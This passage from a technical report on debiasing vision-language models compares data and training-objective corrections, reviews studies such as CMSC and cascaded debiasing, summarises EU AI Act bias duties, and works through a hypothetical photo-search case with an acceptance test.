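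Regularisation still helped after the captions were added, which Chen and Li take as confirmation that the bias doesn't depend on a particular dataset. But improving the data did more than improving the objective on MMHalBench, where the captions alone reduced hallucinations by 7 points and regularisation alone by 2.

The experiment shows that adding these captions was not enough, but it doesn't rule out the data as a cause. All the original examples stayed in the training set, including any that a model could answer without the image, and the captions made up only about a fifth of the new mix. Nobody chose the captions to contradict priors, as workers chose images for VQA v2, and a careful caption of a yellow banana still teaches the model that bananas are yellow. The success of regularisation doesn't rule out a data cause either, because a penalty can compensate for flawed data.

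Lee and Hwang provide more direct evidence that the data matter. They scored each example in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data by how much the picture reduces the loss, which is essentially the contribution defined above, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Keeping the top 70 percent of the examples that include a picture lowered the hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 71.3 to 68.1 percent, whereas keeping a random 70 percent raised it to 74.5. (Their starting rate differs from Chen and Li's for the same model, so comparisons only make sense within each study.)

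Selecting examples lowered accuracy on the general benchmark MMBench from 65.5 to 57.6 percent, although Lee and Hwang's text describes an improvement on all four benchmarks in this comparison. When they also excluded tokens from the loss when the image made little difference to them, MMBench accuracy recovered to 66.3 percent and the hallucination rate fell to 61.8 percent. This step keeps the full text of every selected example but changes which tokens count towards the loss, so it is partly a change to the objective.

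The data and the objective probably cause the problem together. Treating all tokens alike does little harm if most answers need the picture, and text-heavy data do less harm if the objective gives more weight to visual details. The architecture may contribute too. Chen and Li found that freezing the image encoder hardly affected the growth of B, but they also found less language bias in Qwen2.5-VL, which they attribute to its stronger image encoder.

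A better test of the data would replace the examples that a model can answer from text alone, instead of adding captions to them. Each question would come with two pictures that have different answers, such as a yellow banana and a green one, and the training objective would stay the same. If the model still answered "yellow" for green bananas, the instruction data would be an unlikely cause, and the language model's earlier training would be a more likely one.

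## Choosing and combining corrections

A team's options for correcting bias depend first on its access to the model. *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Nagireddy, Ju et al., 2023) recommends correcting the data if the team can modify them, the training if it controls the training, and the outputs if it can only query the model. Within those limits, the choice depends on the kind of bias, the number of products that will use the model, the budget, and whether the team may need to undo the correction.

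| Situation | For data debiasing | For model debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw data and training | Keeps the model from learning the skew, so every later use benefits | Can reduce what balanced data leave behind, such as bias from unlisted proxies |
| Access to weights but not the original data | A few thousand corrected examples can outweigh inherited bias during fine-tuning | Vector edits need no training data, or only a small labelled set |
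| Access to an interface only | Possible only if the provider offers fine-tuning on customers' data | Possible only if the interface returns vectors, which the team can then correct |
| Representation bias | Balanced data help even in the last tenth of training | A small change to a few text vectors may be enough |
| Association bias | Works best from the start of training, and can cover known proxies | Can target particular queries, but may leave proxies in place |
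| A group is almost absent from the data | New examples can supply what is missing | Works only if the model already recognises the group |
| Answers that ignore the image | Pairing each question with two pictures makes guessing from the text less useful | A penalty on learning from text alone helps when the team can't replace the data |
| Many later uses | One correction can serve them all | Each product can have its own target and strength |
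| Small budget | Resampling is cheap if the team is training anyway | Projection needs no training |
| Need for reversibility | The team has to keep the old model or retrain | The team can switch off a vector edit or a LoRA addition |

These considerations can conflict. A company with ten products on one model has good reason to correct the data once. But if one product is a stock photo site that needs equal numbers of men and women, and another is a historical archive that needs accuracy, a single target won't suit both. A reasonable compromise is to correct the worst skews in the data and leave the final adjustment to each product. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues similarly advise balancing the data from the start and adding other methods afterwards.

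*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that changing the data can remove relevant information and hide legitimate differences between groups, while changing the outputs may leave the cause of the bias untouched. Late corrections can still work well in practice. In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025), a correction applied after training gave fairer results than preference training on both bias benchmarks and every model tested. A team that needs a reversible correction therefore doesn't necessarily have to accept more bias.

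Ordinary tuning is worth trying before any of these corrections. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* compared debiasing methods on seven image datasets and found that many did not reliably beat a standard model with well-chosen training settings. The optimiser, learning rate and choice of pretrained weights affected fairness most. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the existing images, was the most dependable improvement. These tests were mostly on classifiers, but any comparison between a debiased model and the original should tune both with equal care. Otherwise, a team may credit the correction with gains that came from tuning.

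### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 10*, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers will also have to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find.

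This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and biometric categorisation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Both dates appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

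Article 10 doesn't prescribe a mitigation method, so a correction to the model could plausibly count as an appropriate measure, but it would not replace the examination of the data. That examination could be a problem for a team that builds a recruitment tool on a model whose training data are private. The amended Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a component specifies the information and technical access it will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

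Measuring bias by ethnicity also involves sensitive personal data. A new Article 4a, already in force, allows teams to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. They may use it only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, may not pass it on to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The permission also covers systems that aren't high-risk, but it does not oblige their providers to look for bias.

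### Combining a dataset, sampling and a new loss

Most research tests one correction at a time. Hort and colleagues surveyed 341 publications on tabular classifiers, and only 70 used more than one type of correction. For multimodal assistants, the most informative combination is in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, which Cheng, Guo and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. Their method has three parts, which they partly tested separately.

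The CMSC dataset contains about 60,000 synthetic pictures for 18 labels, such as "compassionate", "tool user" and "good student". For each label, Stable Diffusion XL generated people of two genders, two age groups and seven races. The researchers used Prompt-to-Prompt to keep pictures of different races similar in other respects. After strict filtering, only 12,019 of the more than 50,000 pictures generated for the test set remained.

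The other two parts depend on the model's own bias, measured as

skew = ln( group's share of the pictures that the model gives a label / group's share of the pictures that really have it )

Suppose half of the pictures of nurses show women, but women make up 80 percent of the pictures that the assistant labels "nurse". The skew is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 for women and ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92 for men.

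Before each pass through the training data, bias-aware sampling changes how often each picture appears. A picture with a positive skew stays with probability 1 / (1 + skew), which is 0.68 for the female nurses. A picture with a negative skew always stays, and the absolute skews of such pictures are added up until the total exceeds 1, when the current picture gets an extra copy. With a skew of −0.92, every second picture of a male nurse gets an extra copy, so each counts 1.5 times on average.

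The rescaled loss multiplies each picture's ordinary loss by exp(−skew). This gives female nurses a weight of 0.625 and male nurses a weight of 2.5, the same weights that joint balancing gave male and female engineers. But the rescaled loss takes its weights from the model's predictions. The training pictures are already balanced, and the weights compensate for what the assistant learned earlier.

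Sampling counts as data debiasing here because it changes the set of examples, while the rescaled loss changes the training objective. On average, though, they have nearly the same effect. Together they give an example of a male nurse almost nine times the influence of an example of a female nurse, compared with four times for the rescaled loss alone. Cheng and colleagues do this deliberately, to counteract the stereotype and not just dilute it with balanced data. The weights move back towards 1 as the skew shrinks, which should limit the risk of overcorrecting.

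To separate the effects, they trained four assistants with the dataset alone, with each addition, and with both. The table gives results on FairFace, which contains real photographs. Each number is the skew of the most neglected group, averaged over the labels, so 0 is ideal.

| Training | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | Qwen-VL-7B | Bunny-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.88 | −3.36 | −1.63 | −1.14 |
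| CMSC dataset | −1.02 | −1.31 | −1.39 | −1.00 |
| Dataset and sampling | −0.92 | −0.82 | −0.80 | −0.99 |
| Dataset and rescaled loss | −0.89 | −1.05 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| All three | −0.86 | −0.71 | −0.77 | −0.90 |

For LLaVA-7B, a skew of −2.88 means the most neglected group typically had only about 6 percent of its proper share of a label. With all three parts, that figure rose to about 42 percent. The dataset alone produced 92 percent of the improvement in skew for LLaVA-7B but only 28 percent for Qwen-VL, where the sampling or the rescaled loss produced most of the rest. These results therefore don't support a general claim that either the data or the objective matters more.

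The sampling and the loss overlap most clearly in Qwen-VL. Adding the sampling to the dataset improved the skew by 0.59, adding the rescaled loss improved it by 0.62, and adding both improved it by 0.63. A team with that model could leave one of them out. In LLaVA-13B, using both was noticeably better than using either. (On the CMSC test pictures, the paper's text credits sampling alone with a skew of −0.62 for Qwen-VL, but its table gives that score to the full method and −0.74 to sampling.)

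The number of labels seems to matter more than the number of pictures. Fine-tuning LLaVA-7B on CMSC reduced its skew on FairFace by 64 percent, compared with 30 percent for SocialCounterfactuals, which has nearly three times as many pictures but covers only occupations. However, the test's labels may be closer to those in CMSC.

The method does little harm to general ability. On three benchmarks, no assistant lost more than about half a point, and Qwen-VL gained 1.5 points on MMBench. By contrast, full fine-tuning with the loss that evened out "yes" and "no" lowered MMBench scores by a quarter. One likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues reward the right label for each picture, so their training never pushes the assistant towards arbitrary answers. A training run takes about 18 GPU hours, which a small team can afford.

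The ablations never apply the sampling or the rescaled loss without the new dataset, so they don't show whether a team could skip making the pictures. Cheng and colleagues also report no repeated runs, which makes differences of a few hundredths hard to interpret. In the test, the assistant must choose a label "based on the race, gender, and age of the face", with no option to decline. An assistant with low skew spreads its judgements more evenly, but it may still judge strangers by their faces.

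The method also handles intersecting groups poorly. Each picture gets a single skew, taken from whichever of the person's attributes has the largest absolute skew. Suppose the assistant gives a label too often to old people (a skew of 0.9) and too rarely to Black people (−0.8). A picture of an old Black man would then get less weight because of his age, and the skew for Black people would have no effect.

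### What studies of tabular classifiers add

In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested far more combinations. They took two corrections for the data, four for the training and three for the outputs, and tested all 50 combinations with at most one from each stage. They applied these combinations to logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on four tabular datasets about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing.

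Two corrections usually gave fairer results than one, but one was better in 44 percent of the comparisons. Adding a third correction was as likely to reduce fairness as to improve it, and it lowered accuracy or F1 in 75 percent of the comparisons. Ghai and colleagues therefore suggest that teams should typically stop at two.

The choice of corrections to combine can matter more than their number. One combination of three corrections ranked among the best ten on more measures than any other. Another combination, which differed only in its last step, appeared most often among the worst ten. Both last steps changed the classifier's decisions after training, but one favoured the disadvantaged group in uncertain cases, and the other was designed to equalise error rates.

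Ghai and colleagues also measured the effect on each group. With no correction, the average F1 score was 69 percent for the privileged group and 63 percent for the disadvantaged group. With three corrections, the scores were 61 and 49 percent, so the disadvantaged group lost more. On the income data, 13 corrections or combinations narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifier wrongly predicted a low income, but ten of them made that error more common for at least one gender.

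In 2023, Nagireddy and colleagues showed that the effect of a second correction depends on how much bias the first one leaves. They ran nine sequences of corrections on seven tabular datasets and measured

disparate impact = P(favourable decision | disadvantaged group) / P(favourable decision | privileged group)

where 1 means equal rates. For datasets with an original ratio below 0.6, there were two typical outcomes. If correcting the data left the ratio below 0.8, changing the training as well did not help, but giving the disadvantaged group the favourable decision in uncertain cases did. If correcting the data had already brought the ratio close to 1, a further correction often pushed it well above 1, so that the model now disadvantaged the other group. When the original ratio was above 0.6, correcting the data was usually enough, and a second step typically changed little.

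The rankings of particular methods probably don't carry over to multimodal models. In these datasets, gender or race is a column in a table, while a photograph reveals it through many features at once. Ghai and colleagues also didn't test a large pretrained model with biases of its own, and they used default settings for every method, which may have put some at a disadvantage. The need to measure after every step does carry over, as does the need to measure each group's results as well as the gap between groups. The results from the four assistants fit this, since the benefit of adding a second technique ranged from almost nothing to substantial.

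### Why corrections overlap, conflict or overshoot

Corrections are redundant when they remove the same thing, which may be why An and colleagues got no extra benefit from correcting both of CLIP's encoders. The second correction can still do damage, for example by removing information the model needs.

Two corrections can conflict when they aim for different kinds of fairness. Suppose 20 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women in a collection are engineers. A perfect classifier makes no errors for either gender, so its error rates are equal, but it labels twice as many men as engineers, proportionally. A correction that equalizes labelling rates has to introduce errors, and one that equalizes error rates will then work against it. Nagireddy and colleagues advise using the same criterion at every stage. Joint balancing can also prevent this conflict, because if 10 percent of each gender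 are engineers, a perfect classifier satisfies both criteria.

Overshooting happens when a team calculates a correction for the original model and applies it to one that is already partly corrected. This risk is greatest for corrections of a fixed size. If the vector for "engineer" leans towards men by 0.28 and fine-tuning reduces this to 0.10, subtracting the original 0.28 leaves a lean of 0.18 towards women. Projection removes whatever lean remains in the chosen direction, so it would reduce the 0.10 to zero.

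A team can avoid most overshooting by remeasuring bias before each correction and stopping once it is small enough. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) does this for image generators with InterMit, a procedure for correcting several biases. The user gives each bias a priority, for example 0.5 for gender, 0.3 for race and 0.2 for age. A table of earlier measurements records how correcting one bias changes the others. InterMit corrects the bias whose correction best serves the priorities, generates new pictures, and measures again. It repeats this only while the weighted average bias is above a set threshold.

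### A hypothetical case: searching for "engineer"

In this hypothetical case with invented numbers, a team runs a photo library that uses an open CLIP-style model for search. The team has the model's weights but not its training data. A search for "engineer" returns 85 men among the first 100 results, and the team wants about 50.

The team first needs to find out whether the model is at fault, since most of the engineers pictured in the library may be men. It builds a test collection of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, including 200 engineers of each gender. The same search returns 78 men from this collection, so most of the skew comes from the model. If it had returned about 50, the team would have needed to acquire more photographs of female engineers instead.

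Next, the team checks whether the model responds to the person or to the surroundings. The average cosine similarity with "engineer" is 0.020 higher for photographs of male engineers than for those of female engineers. The team edits 100 of the photographs so that only the person's perceived gender changes. The gap between the male and female versions of the same picture is 0.008. The remaining 0.012 must come from other differences between the photographs, and the team notices that the men more often wear hard hats or stand beside machines. Removing gender from the text vector would therefore close only about two fifths of the 0.020 gap.

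This makes data debiasing a sensible first correction. The team collects 4,000 photographs from 40 occupations in which hard hats, machines and offices appear equally often with men and women. It edits every photograph into a male and a female version with matching captions, so traces of editing don't reveal the gender. It mixes in ordinary image-caption pairs to protect the model's general ability and fine-tunes with LoRA, which it can switch off later. The gap falls to 0.009, of which only 0.002 comes from the surroundings.

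Most of the remaining bias is a response to gender itself, so the second correction projects the gender direction out of the text vectors. The team calculates that direction from the fine-tuned model and skips the projection whenever a query names a gender. It leaves the image vectors unchanged because users still need to be able to search for women or men.

| Version | Similarity gap | Men in the top 100 | Max Skew |
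|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.020 | 78 | 0.44 |
| Projection only | 0.012 | 69 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.009 | 64 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.002 | 54 | 0.08 |

Testing all four versions shows that both corrections contribute, because they address different causes. If projection alone had brought the number of men to 55, the team could have skipped the fine-tuning.

The order of corrections matters too. Suppose the team had used a correction like Bend-VLM's second step, which shifts the text vector until average pictures of men and women match it equally well. If they calculated the shift on the original model, it would offset a gap of 0.020 in favour of men. If they then applied that same shift after fine-tuning, it would leave a gap of about 0.011 in favour of women, and most of the results would show women.

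### The acceptance test

The team should set its limits before it sees the results, and test on photographs it did not use for either correction. The limits below, like the case, are hypothetical examples.

| Check | What the team tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | Ten phrasings of the query, such as "an engineer at work" | Average Max Skew of at most 0.12 |
| Unseen labels | 30 occupations that were not in the fine-tuning data, including some that the model links with women | Average Max Skew falls, and no occupation gets clearly worse |
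| Intersecting groups | Shares by gender and skin tone together | Max Skew of at most 0.20 |
| General ability | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary caption searches, and recognition of occupations in each group | No loss of more than 1 point overall or for any group |
| Legitimate gender recognition | Queries such as "a female engineer", "a man repairing a bicycle" and "a bride" | At most 1 point more errors than the original model |
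| Later fine-tuning | All of these checks again | The same limits |

A limit of zero for the original problem would be unrealistic. Max Skew is positive whether men or women are overrepresented, so chance differences don't cancel out when the team averages over queries. If each of 100 results were equally likely to show a man or a woman, the average Max Skew would still be between 0.07 and 0.08. The 54 men in the corrected search are therefore compatible with no bias.

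Testing on unseen labels matters because a correction may not work beyond its training examples. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-VL only on personality labels, the highest skew for those labels fell from 2.58 to 1.25 on average. It also fell for roles such as "tool user", from 2.27 to 0.35, but hardly changed for education, from 2.41 to 2.35. A team that tested only on those roles would have missed the result for education. The unseen occupations should include ones like "nurse", where pushing every result towards women would increase the bias.

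Balanced totals can hide a skew in intersecting groups. Suppose 100 results show 40 lighter-skinned men, 10 darker-skinned men, 10 lighter-skinned women and 40 darker-skinned women. The results are balanced by gender and by skin tone, but if the target for each of the four groups is 25, Max Skew is ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. The check needs more than 100 results when there are many groups. With two genders and seven racial categories, each group would have only about seven places, and the measured skew would mostly reflect chance.

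The limit for each group follows the "no harm" rule in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which requires that no group do worse than with the well-tuned original model. Suppose the original model recognises 80 percent of the male engineers and 60 percent of the female ones. A corrected model that recognises 82 percent of the men and 74 percent of the women passes, although a gap remains. One that recognises 70 percent of both has no gap but fails, because it does worse for men than the original. The rule can't apply to the search results themselves, because a page has 100 places and women can gain places only if men lose them.

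A strict limit on gender recognition errors is realistic. In *BioPro* (2025), two methods that reduced bias in image generation got an explicitly requested gender wrong only 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the time. Not every method is this accurate, as the failures of projection in Stable Diffusion showed. Queries that only imply a gender, such as "a bride", are a harder test because the rule for skipping the projection may miss them.

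If the model fails a check, the team can repeat the test with each correction switched off in turn to find which one is responsible. The team should also document its work for whoever maintains the model next. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) offers a template with fields for where in the pipeline a correction acts and which combinations of attributes it can handle.

The test has to be repeatable because later fine-tuning can undo both corrections. New training data may link hard hats with men again, and any change to the text encoder can move the gender direction, so the old projection removes the wrong component. The team should recalculate the direction after every such change and then run all the checks. Repeat tests need some planning in the EU, because Article 4a may require the team to delete any ethnicity labels on the test photographs once it has corrected the bias, which is before the next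 test. Synthetic test pictures would avoid the problem if the team has checked that they give similar results to real ones.
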